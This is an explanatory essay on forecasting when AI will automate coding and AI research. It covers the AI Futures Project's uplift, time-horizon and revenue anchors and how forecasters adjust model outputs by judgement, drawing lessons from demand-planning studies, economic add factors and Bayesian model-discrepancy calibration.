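Counting from August 2026, that leads to May 2028. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | 44 |
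| Present uplift is 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Required uplift is 32 | 25 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 18 |

The values in every row but the last come from the project's discussion of its evidence. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from METR's productivity trial, as roughly a lower bound. The 4 was the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. The full AI Futures Model puts the required uplift at 32, but Kokotajlo used 20 because companies can also use AI for coding less efficiently than people would.

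The doubling time has the weakest support. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The later survey covered an AI unusually far ahead of the company's trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who believed growth was slower. Staff probably overestimate their uplift, but a constant exaggeration would distort the doubling time less than the level of uplift.

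The last row of the table applies a d of 0.9 to uplift, which moves the date by only three months. The same change moved the date by 40 months in the time horizon example, because acceleration had 16 doublings to build up over instead of four. The guess about the shape of the curve matters less when the quantity is closer to its target, even though the guess itself is no better.

Uplift has a conceptual weakness that time horizon does not. A reader of the AI Futures Project's update pointed out that a company cannot dismiss its programmers just because AI makes them faster, since AI must also be able to work without them. The project expected AI to take over coding gradually, so that uplift indicates how much is left. That seems reasonable, but the last few tasks could take longer to automate than the trend suggests.

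### Three anchors for one model

The AI Futures Project kept its large model alongside the small one. The large model needs a value for the effective compute an Automated Coder requires, and the project now estimates this in three ways, which it calls anchors. One, the time horizon anchor, works as before, with d setting the shape of the curve. Another, the uplift anchor, uses present uplift and its doubling time, and the model then calculates the requirement from its own automation curve.

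The revenue anchor relates the leading company's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the forecasters guess what a company's revenue would be when it first had an Automated Coder. Several readers trusted this anchor least. A company can sell more of the same AI, or get customers to commit to more spending, without making the AI more capable. Competition can also hold revenue down while capability rises.

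Each forecaster weights the anchors, and the simulation mixes the results. Uplift gets the most weight, about half in Kokotajlo's case, because its target is clearer and its growth is closer to exponential. Time horizon is easier to measure, and the project considers it a more direct indicator of coding ability than revenue. According to a reader who quoted the AI Futures Project's website, Kokotajlo's uplift anchor put the Automated Coder at October 2027, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031. That is seven months earlier than the date from the three-parameter calculation. In the large model, uplift doubles faster as the milestone approaches, and AI speeds up the growth of effective compute.

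The three anchors gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck by this, described the methods as independent, and became slightly more confident in the forecast. The more errors the methods share, the less their agreement should raise anyone's confidence. If each method has a typical error of 12 months, the average of the three has a typical error of about 7 months when the errors are independent and nearly 11 months when they have a correlation of 0.7.

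The three anchors have much in common. Each sets only the effective compute required, and the same forecasts of computing power, staff and software progress then convert that into a date. All three use the same estimate of present uplift to calibrate the automation curve. The same people chose the values, often by judgement. The AI Futures Project said that its forecasters had tried not to look at the results while choosing, but might still have leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift parameters.

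By April 2026, when the AI Futures Project published its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo had already moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had brought his forward by a similar amount.

### The November revision

The anchors had agreed, but three months later METR's assessment of Anthropic implied a speed-up that was very unlikely even under Kokotajlo's model-based forecast. Lifland and colleagues responded by trying several simple models as well as the large one. These forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than the Automated Coder.

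| Method | Median or central date |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Rising research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the new estimate | February 2027 |

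For the last row, the forecasters did not change the model or its parameter ranges, but kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. This is an easy way to update a complicated model, because nobody has to decide which of the 33 parameters was wrong. However, it relies on the few simulations at the fast end of the original forecast, a part that the forecasters had little reason to get exactly right. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates became later.

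The revision also depends on AI having caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted METR's conclusion that it had, and noted that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that more computing power for experiments was a likely cause. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, suggested instead that Anthropic may have benefited later from the training method OpenAI used for its reasoning models. OpenAI's progress on the ECI had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced those models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025.

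In Kwa's first equation, more computing power for experiments would raise C, and a new training method would raise S for a while, but neither requires a higher f. If either explanation is right, the filter kept the wrong simulations, and the simple models based on the speed-up forecast progress that is too fast for the same reason.

### Which omissions mattered

Kwa's model has 25 fewer parameters than the AI Futures Model, but most of what it leaves out seems to have little effect on when AI automates research. Ignoring substitution between tasks changed a relationship that was already very weak in the larger model. The division of returns between labour and computing power also hardly mattered. The reader's test of bottlenecks moved the date by about two years, while changing d could move it by 21 years.

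An omission can also be harmless in one model and harmful in another. Kwa could leave out any limit on the progress that computing power brings because the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold during the forecast. The AI Futures Project member pointed out that the ratio does not stay within that range in the larger model, where AI eventually does all the coding and labour grows far more. Adding full automation back to Kwa's model would therefore mean changing the first equation too.

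Whether a forecaster can leave out research taste also depends on the question. They can leave it out when estimating when AI will do 99% of research tasks, but not when estimating how quickly superintelligence would follow. By November, the simplest model in the AI Futures Project's update was based on research taste.

Lifland's estimates suggested that d falls as tasks get longer. A model could include that with another parameter or two, but nobody has the data to estimate them, so more detail would not have fixed d. Better analysis of existing results does help with other parts of the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3.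 At 5 months per doubling, time horizons grow by that factor in six months.

The choice of tasks makes a larger difference. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated values were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's, a difference of just over five doublings, or about two years. In the other direction, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast 50% time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. A forecaster can't use a more elaborate curve to determine which of these sets of tasks represents the job.

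Uplift avoids that choice because it refers to the work programmers at AI companies do. Using uplift has not removed much uncertainty so far. Values of present uplift from 1.04 to 4 put the Automated Coder 13 to 44 months away, a range of 31 months, while values of d from 0.9 to 1 gave a range of 40 months. But researchers can try to measure present uplift now, while nobody can observe the fifteenth doubling of the time horizon until it happens.

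Epoch AI made one such attempt with 41 main contributors to OpenAI's public Codex software. It asked AI models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, the contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates only as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or chosen different things to build.

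## Adjusting a model's output by judgement

The AI Futures Model's developers run it with the parameter values they find most plausible, then adjust the resulting dates by judgement to reach their own all-things-considered forecast. They usually publish this forecast alongside the model output, so readers can compare the size of each adjustment with the reasons for it.

### How three forecasters adjusted their models

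| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Model output | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, 2025 | Median for a superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Median for an Automated Coder | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Median for an Automated Coder | 2029 | 2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% |

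In December 2025, Lifland's main reason for a later date was that the model probably contained mistakes nobody had found yet. Lifland also thought training data might run short. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, and Lifland guessed that modelling data separately would delay the predicted progress a little, at least if companies could not rely fully on data generated by AI.

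Lifland adjusted in the opposite direction for the period after the Automated Coder, raising the chance that superintelligence would follow within three years from 43% to 60%. The model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy, all of which would make takeoff faster.

Readers can disagree with any of these reasons, but the summary combines unknown mistakes and data shortages into a single delay of about a year and a half. If somebody later added a term for training data to the model, that number alone would not show how much of the delay to remove.

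Kokotajlo's rule was simpler. It moved every date back by one year and then widened the range in both directions. Anyone can repeat that calculation, but the reasons for it are harder to follow because they conflicted. Kokotajlo felt that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, and some private information also pointed to earlier dates. But Kokotajlo also wanted to err on the side of caution and had doubts about the time horizon trend. When Kokotajlo tested that trend in the model, replacing accelerating growth with steady exponential growth moved the Automated Coder to 2034, but also using the faster doubling time of recent years brought it back to 2030.

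Kokotajlo planned to revisit the forecast within about three months and expected to move it earlier, which suggests that it did not yet reflect some of the evidence. A forecaster's current probability should equal the value they expect it to have later, on average, so a forecaster who expects to raise it has a reason to raise it now.

In August 2026, Brendan Halstead wrote part of the adjustment as rules for the simulation. One rule limits the length of the takeoff, which is the time from an Automated Coder to an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For each run, the computer picks a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability, and shortens any takeoff that exceeds it. Another rule sets a minimum of six months in a randomly chosen quarter of the runs. The maximum allows for the automation of chip research and production, and the minimum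 allows for unknown steps in AI research that companies cannot speed up.

Writing the rules down lets anyone check whether they match the reasons for them. Halstead thought that automating chip research and production would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. But the cap shortens only half of simulated eight-year takeoffs, to five or two years, and leaves the other half unchanged. It therefore only halves the probability of a takeoff longer than five years, for example from 30% to 15%. The rules also don't include the reasons for their numbers, such as why the floor applies to a quarter of runs instead of half.

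Halstead's change from 70% to 60% was an ordinary judgement, but reweighting the runs carried it through to the later milestones. Suppose 70% of the runs reach an Automated Coder by January 2030 and the forecaster wants those runs to count for 60%. Each of them gets a weight of 60/70, or about 0.86, and each of the others gets 40/30, or about 1.33. The weighted runs then give a new forecast for every later milestone and keep any link between late dates and slow takeoffs. Adding a year to each milestone instead would lose that link. Halstead reweighted the runs for the whole range of dates.

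That August, Kokotajlo moved the model's forecast for the Automated Coder only one month earlier. He based this change on a comparison with the AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they revised to about 75% in July. If progress continued at 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027; at 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. The estimated pace depends on how they average the predictions. In February, averaging by category gave 58–66%, while the mean over individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%.

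### Judging an adjustment before the outcome is known

Only the 2025 adjustment has been even tentatively evaluated. In December 2025, Lifland was glad to have moved the old model's date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, because 2030 now looked "more right". No such coder had arrived, so Lifland could only compare forecasts, using a newer model and the mistakes found in the old one.

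Eleven months later, Lifland and colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. A superhuman coder would presumably arrive by then too, which would reverse the earlier comparison and make the model's date of December 2028 closer than the adjusted date of 2030. If "2030" means the middle of the year, the halfway point between the two dates is September 2029. The adjustment will have improved the forecast if a superhuman coder arrives after that and worsened it if one arrives before. For Lifland's December 2025 adjustment, the halfway point is around September 2031.

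Other forecasters are less sure about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year at not far below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Lifland's December 2025 adjustment looked too large within months. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland's all-things-considered median for the Automated Coder had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, slightly earlier than the model output Lifland had thought too early in December. After new results came in, Lifland had shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4.5. Kokotajlo had shortened it to 4 months and, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, had also reduced the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. That reduction was also a judgement, but Kokotajlo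 applied it to a model parameter instead of the final forecast. Comparing model outputs with adjusted forecasts therefore misses the judgement used to set parameters.

Even a real outcome would be weak evidence of whether adjusting works. If forecasters chose the direction of each adjustment by tossing a coin, many adjustments would still look like successes. Someone whose adjustments truly improve 60% of forecasts would need about 150 independent forecasts to have a good chance of distinguishing that record from coin tossing. The AI forecasters have made only a handful of adjustments, mostly about the same few events, so one surprise could make nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong.

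### What company records show

Businesses adjust thousands of sales forecasts and soon learn how much they actually sold. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. They compared the accuracy of statistical forecasts before and after adjustment, interviewed the forecasters and watched the meetings where managers approved the changes.

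On average, the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. At the companies other than the retailer, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points.

Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference and sometimes did harm. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong, so forecasters make one only when they have reliable information about a coming event. Forecasters seemed to make many small changes only to show that somebody had looked at the forecast. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, then tire and accept the rest.

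Downward adjustments were much more useful than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, as when a forecaster raises a forecast from 600 units to 650 and the company sells 580. If the three companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism about promotions and price cuts, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. Percentage errors may exaggerate the difference, because a forecast can be at most 100% too low but can be too high by any percentage.

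The retailer's results looked far worse, with upward adjustments raising its average error from 32% to 65%. But its forecasters were often estimating how much stock would meet all but the most extreme demand, not expected sales. They might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550 to avoid running out, and still call the result a forecast. They had never written down what "forecast" meant, so other managers could easily have taken 550 as the expected sales.

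The AI forecasters had a similar problem until August 2026. Their supporting documents implied that their dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down, but some forecasters had been assuming no such slowdown. Two adjusted medians for the same milestone were therefore not necessarily forecasts of the same thing. The forecasters have since agreed to forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible.

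A later study makes the case for adjustment look weaker. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and analysed them all the same way. Adjustments typically reduced bias and improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, and the results varied between datasets. Upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, especially when they were large.

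The usual argument for adjusting a forecast is that people have information the model lacks. Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of such information. The forecasters seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative cues. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a talk on the same data, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) mentioned a large error in the previous forecast as one possible prompt for an adjustment. If last month's error was random, it gives no reason to change this month's forecast.

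Adjusted forecasts can still be useful if the company corrects them. Fildes and colleagues found that a debiasing procedure improved adjusted forecasts. A simple debiasing procedure compares a planner's past adjustments with the actual outcomes. Suppose a planner's upward changes have averaged 100 units, but sales in those cases have exceeded the statistical forecast by an average of only 40 units. The company could then keep 40% of the planner's next upward change. This is the same idea as shrinkage, with the fraction taken from the planner's record.

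To do this, a company has to record the statistical forecast, the adjusted forecast and the outcome. Recording the reasons for adjustments also helps, because the company can then treat promotions differently from, say, price rises. In a survey of 149 forecasters, mostly in the United States, 69% of companies claimed to record their reasons, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. The AI forecasters write down their reasons but have no outcomes from which to calculate a correction.

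### Add factors in economic models

Economists often adjust a model one equation at a time instead of changing its final forecast. Suppose an equation forecasts consumer spending of $500 billion next quarter, and the forecaster expects a tax refund to add $5 billion. The forecaster adds this amount, called an add factor, to the equation's result, and the model then calculates the effects on imports, employment and output. Changing the output forecast directly could give the same growth figure, but the forecasts for imports and employment would no longer be consistent with it.

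To find out whether such adjustments help, a researcher needs both the adjusted and unadjusted forecasts from the same model, and forecasters seldom publish both. Stephen McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, obtained them from four prominent forecasters of the US economy and published the comparison in 1990. Adjustment improved 62% of the 841 forecasts made one quarter ahead. The share ranged from 55% to 68% across the four forecasters and differed much more between variables.

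| Variable | Improved, one quarter ahead | Improved, four quarters ahead | Improved, eight quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term interest rates | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| Consumer prices | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| Price deflator for national output | 59% | 72% | 85% |
| National output after inflation | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Imports | 36% | 28% | 44% |
| All variables | 62% | 57% | 58% |

Interest rates are the clearest case of forecasters having information the model lacked. The models used quarterly data, but forecasters could see current rates, so they already knew part of the answer. For imports, they had little reliable current data, and their adjustments usually made the forecast worse. But access to current data does not explain every result, since adjustments improved 74% of one-quarter forecasts of corporate profits, even though profit figures come out late.

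Adjusted forecasts of national output were no more likely than unadjusted ones to be closer to the actual figure at four or eight quarters. The price deflator is an exception to the decline in the benefit of adjustment at longer horizons, but each forecaster had made only four to six forecasts of it at eight quarters. The general decline is discouraging for forecasts of AI several years ahead, where forecasters have no equivalent of today's interest rate to guide them.

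McNees also compared adjusted forecasts with those from separate models whose owners refused to adjust them. The adjusted forecasts were usually more accurate, but this may have been because their underlying models were better. The results also changed over time. One unadjusted statistical model was the most accurate at forecasting business investment in the early 1980s, by a sizeable margin, but the least accurate in the late 1980s. A forecaster who decided never to adjust that forecast because of its early success would have done badly later in the decade.

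### Why a crude correction can work

A forecaster can also set an add factor without judgement, by adding the equation's latest error to the next forecast. Economists call this an intercept correction because it shifts the equation's constant term, or intercept. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry showed why this can help after a structural break, a lasting change in how the economy behaves.

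Suppose a model always forecasts inflation at its past average of 2%, and a structural break raises the average to 5%. Random noise moves inflation by about 1 point either way. The model's forecasts are now too low by 3 points on average, and their expected squared error is 3² + 1² = 10. A forecaster who adds the model's latest error to its next forecast corrects for the 3 points but also adds the latest quarter's noise. The corrected forecast is off only because of that noise and the next quarter's, so its expected squared error is 1² + 1² = 2.

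If there has been no break, the same correction raises the expected squared error from 1 to 2. The correction helps if the break is larger than the typical size of the noise. This is the basic rule again, since the latest error is an estimate of the break with a standard error equal to that noise. Averaging the last four errors reduces the expected squared error without a break to 1.25, but after a break it takes four quarters for all four errors to include it.

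The correction works even when forecasters don't know why inflation rose, but it can also mislead them. If a strike disrupted the economy for one quarter, adding the latest error to the next quarter's forecast carries over the strike's effect after the strike has ended.

The unadjusted forecasts in McNees's comparison already included corrections for recent errors, made by fixed rules. The 62% therefore measures what judgement added beyond those mechanical corrections.

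For AI progress, adding a constant to a model's forecasts is often the wrong correction. When the growth rate has changed, the forecaster has to correct the model's growth rate. Suppose a model expects an index of AI capabilities to rise by 15 points a year, but the index has begun to rise by 30. After one year the forecast is 15 points too low. Adding 15 to every later forecast removes the current error, but the corrected forecast is 15 points too low again a year later and 30 too low after two years.

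The forecaster also has to decide whether the change will last. In December 2025, Kokotajlo noticed faster progress since 2024 but leaned towards treating it as temporary. AI companies had recently started to use far more computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains AI through trial and reward, and could not keep increasing that amount at the same rate. This was a specific reason to expect a slowdown, unlike the general chance of unknown mistakes. But by April, new results had continued the fast trend.

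### Counting the same influence twice

In the appliance example, an analyst and a manager each allowed for saturation because neither knew what the other had done. Double counting is harder to notice when the first allowance is in the data. Suppose a shop normally sells 500 units a month and runs a promotion every April that raises sales to 600. A seasonal model fitted to several years of sales will already forecast 600 for April, so a planner who adds 20% for the promotion gets 720. The planner should adjust only for the difference between this year's promotion and the usual one.

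Lifland's adjustment for data shortages carries the same risk. The forecasters estimated the pace of software progress from years when companies already had to find enough training data, so the model includes the effect of any past shortage. Only a worsening shortage would justify a later date. Lifland did recognise that data might be more or less of a bottleneck than the model assumes.

In August, Halstead considered the worry that untrustworthy AI, rather than a lack of technical skill, would hold back the automation of coding. Halstead pointed out that the trend in coding uplift should already reflect this, because unreliable AI had been reducing uplift all along. Unreliability would justify a further adjustment only if trustworthiness improved more slowly than technical skill and unreliability came to limit uplift more than before.

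General caution can also enter a forecast more than once. If a forecaster multiplies three growth factors together and sets each one 10% lower than seems right, to be safe, the result is already 27% lower. Taking another 20% off the final figure for the same reason makes it 42% lower than the original. Someone who sees only the last adjustment would think the forecaster had allowed 20% for caution.

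Double counting is a particular danger with an allowance for unknown mistakes, because the allowance has no defined contents. A forecaster can check whether a model already includes promotions, but not whether it already includes "anything we haven't thought of". Lifland made the allowance smaller when the model was better tested. That is sensible, although mistakes in a model can make its dates too late as well as too early. A forecaster with no reason to expect more of one kind would naturally widen the range of dates and leave the median where it is.

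### Which way to adjust AI forecasts

The rule of thumb in demand planning that upward adjustments deserve distrust has no obvious equivalent in forecasting AI progress. Planners err upwards because people around them want high sales. Forecasters of AI may have reasons to err in either direction. A company raising money benefits if people expect rapid progress, while an independent forecaster may look gullible for predicting it.

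Most recent errors in forecasting AI progress have been underestimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, but only slightly. Someone who allowed six to 18 months for what these leaders expected within six would have done fairly well.

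Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it in several cases. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

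One cause was that Todd often chose a forecast about halfway between two trends. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the halfway forecast has the lowest expected squared error. If the slow outcome is 0 and the fast one is 1, a forecast of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 either way, while a forecast of 0 or 1 has an average squared error of 0.5. But a single number in the middle hides the fact that the forecaster expects one trend or the other and thinks a result in between is unlikely. The best forecast by this measure also depends on the probabilities, so someone who gives the fast trend a 75% chance should forecast 0.75.

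Todd also judged improvements on the wrong scale. When AI improves steadily by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who adjusts a forecast by adding the same few percentage points each year will underestimate scores once they start to climb. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts afterwards.

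Averaging with other people's forecasts does not remove an error that everyone shares, and adjusting towards expert opinion would have made many of these forecasts worse. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and moving closer to the experts would have lowered it further.

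Kokotajlo used a doubling time of 5 months instead of 3.5 in the simple uplift model, partly in deference to colleagues. This change delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by six months. Deferring to colleagues is reasonable when they have looked at different evidence. If they are relying on a general sense that things usually take longer, and the forecaster has already allowed for that, deferring to them is another form of double counting.

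Todd's comparison supports only limited conclusions. The forecasts are not independent, because a single speed-up in AI progress made many of them too low at once. Most people correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far. Todd's own median for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high. Most of the forecasts had no published model output behind them, so the comparison shows the direction of people's errors but not whether adjusting a model made those errors larger.

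Forecasts for the end of 2025 were also more accurate than Todd's examples might suggest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on several tests. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench. Their forecasts were too low by about 13 points on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, and by 20 points on Cybench, which tests hacking skills. Forecasters had again underestimated progress on the tests they got wrong, but adding 20 points to every median to compensate would have made the accurate forecasts too high.

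AI 2027 was one of the most accurate forecasts in Todd's comparison, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace. It was therefore right to allow for somewhat slower progress than its scenario showed. But even AI 2027 underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Delaying everything in the scenario equally would have improved most of its predictions but made its revenue prediction worse.

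After METR's report on Anthropic, many forecasters moved their dates sharply earlier. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction but thought much of the change was late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster internal progress for months. Tadepalli objected that people were now moving too quickly. METR's findings concern the automation of AI research. They do not show how soon a Superhuman AI Researcher would lead to AI that matches top experts in every kind of cognitive work. People who expect slow progress usually doubt that step, because data from other fields may be hard to collect. By this argument, a forecaster who accepts METR's findings should bring forward the date for automated research, but needs separate evidence to shorten the time between that and the later milestone.

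## Putting the omitted part back as a written correction

Lifland and Jurkovic's entry for unknown gaps gives no cause for the missing months, but anyone can see how many months there are and change the number. This approach falls between modelling an influence and adjusting the final forecast by judgement. Statisticians developed a general form of it in 2001. Economists use a version to allow for climate damage they cannot measure, and the UN's climate panel has tried several versions for the rapid loss of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, which is poorly understood.

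### Reality as the model plus a discrepancy

Scientists often use measurements to set a model's unknown parameters, which they call calibration. The usual method treats each measurement as the model output plus random noise. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, put another term between the two:

reality(x) = model(x, θ) + δ(x)

measurement(x) = reality(x) + noise

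Here x is the condition of the measurement, such as a date or a temperature, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The new term, δ(x), is the model discrepancy, the amount by which reality differs from the model output even when the parameters have their true values. Repeating a measurement many times averages out the noise but not the discrepancy, which is the same every time. Economists' intercept corrections are a simple case in which δ is the same for every x.

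Nobody knows δ in advance, so Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a probability distribution. They used a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over whole curves instead of single numbers. They started by assuming that the discrepancy is zero on average and has similar values at similar x. Each measurement then narrows the range of plausible curves, mostly near the x where it was taken.

### A machine that loses work to friction

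Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, tested this approach on an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. The model is work = βx, where x is effort and β is the machine's efficiency before friction matters. The true β is 0.65. But friction takes a growing share as effort rises, and the work the machine really does is

0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At an effort of 4, that gives 2.17 units of work instead of the 2.60 predicted with the true β. The curve bends so gently that detecting the curvature requires a lot of data.

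*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) lists the results of fitting the straight line and ignoring the discrepancy. The measurements in this table cover efforts from 0.1 to 4.

| Number of measurements | Estimate of β | Standard error | Standard errors below the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 |

More data make the analyst more certain of a wrong answer. With unlimited data, the estimate would settle at 0.565 with no apparent uncertainty. The estimate also depends on which efforts are measured. Unlimited data would give 0.605 for efforts up to 2 and 0.529 for efforts from 2 to 6. An estimate that changes with the range measured is a useful warning that the model lacks something.

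The error carries over into predictions. For an effort of 6, the analyst with 91 measurements would predict 3.43 units of work, with a 95% interval from about 3.28 to 3.57, but the machine does 3.00. Learning the true β would make this prediction worse, because 0.65 × 6 is 3.90. The fitted value is wrong partly because it compensates for some of the friction, so correcting the parameter means having to account for that friction separately.

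O'Hagan's other example is closer to a forecasting problem. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools, and the analyst has to predict the peak with a model that gets the cooling slightly wrong. The real peak is 12.2 degrees, after 2.24 units of time. Fitted to 91 measurements spread over the first two units, the model predicts a peak of 14.8 degrees after 3.61 units, with standard errors of only 0.4 degrees and 0.13 units.

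### Why the correction needs outside knowledge

Adding a discrepancy term, δ, to the machine model removes the false confidence but does not recover β. The table shows two ways of splitting the same results between the model and δ.

| Effort | Real work | Discrepancy if β is 0.65 | Discrepancy if β is 0.565 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 1.18 | −0.12 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 2.17 | −0.43 | −0.09 |
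| 6 | 3.00 | −0.90 | −0.39 |

In both cases, the model and the discrepancy add up to exactly the real work. This is true for any β, so no number of measurements can show which split is right.

With Kennedy and O'Hagan's standard Gaussian process, the range for β became much wider and no longer narrowed around a wrong value as data accumulated, although it still did not include 0.65. Predictions for an effort of 1.5, well inside the range of the data, were accurate and improved with more measurements. Predictions for an effort of 6 did not improve, because every measurement was at 4 or below. Far from the data, the estimated discrepancy returns to zero, its assumed starting value, so the prediction is just the fitted straight line.

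Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then used what an engineer would know about friction. Losses are zero at zero effort, start off negligible, and grow as effort increases. In the equation, δ and its slope are both zero at x = 0, and the slope is negative at 0.5 and 1.5. This rules out the last column of the table, where the machine would do more work than its efficiency allows at low effort. The analysis recovered the true β only with realistic assumptions of this kind. Predicting far outside the data is harder still, because it also requires knowing how the losses behave there.

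Later work has not solved this problem. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) also states that calibration in general requires prior knowledge to pin down either the parameters or the discrepancy. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) still treats describing the discrepancy as a central challenge.

A forecast for several years ahead is like the prediction for an effort of 6. The model's past errors are a fair guide to its errors over the next few months. Beyond that, a correction is only as good as the forecaster's reasons for expecting the error to grow, shrink or stay the same. The appliance company has such a reason, since it knows that market saturation increases and does not reverse. But its observed growth rate has the same flaw as the fitted β, because the record already includes a little saturation.

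### Climate damage that nobody has measured

The economist William Nordhaus developed the DICE model to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from climate change. Governments use it to estimate the social cost of carbon, the total harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. By 2017, US regulations with more than $1 trillion in estimated benefits had relied on such figures.

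DICE represents all climate damage with one equation, in which the share of world output lost is a constant multiplied by the square of the warming. Nordhaus (2017), in *Revisiting the social cost of carbon*, estimated the constant from a survey of 26 damage studies. Sixteen of them contained independent estimates, and he gave nine of those full weight. He then added 25% to cover sectors the studies had left out, harm to things without a market price, and catastrophes. This raised the estimated loss at 3 °C of warming from about 1.7% of output to 2.1%.

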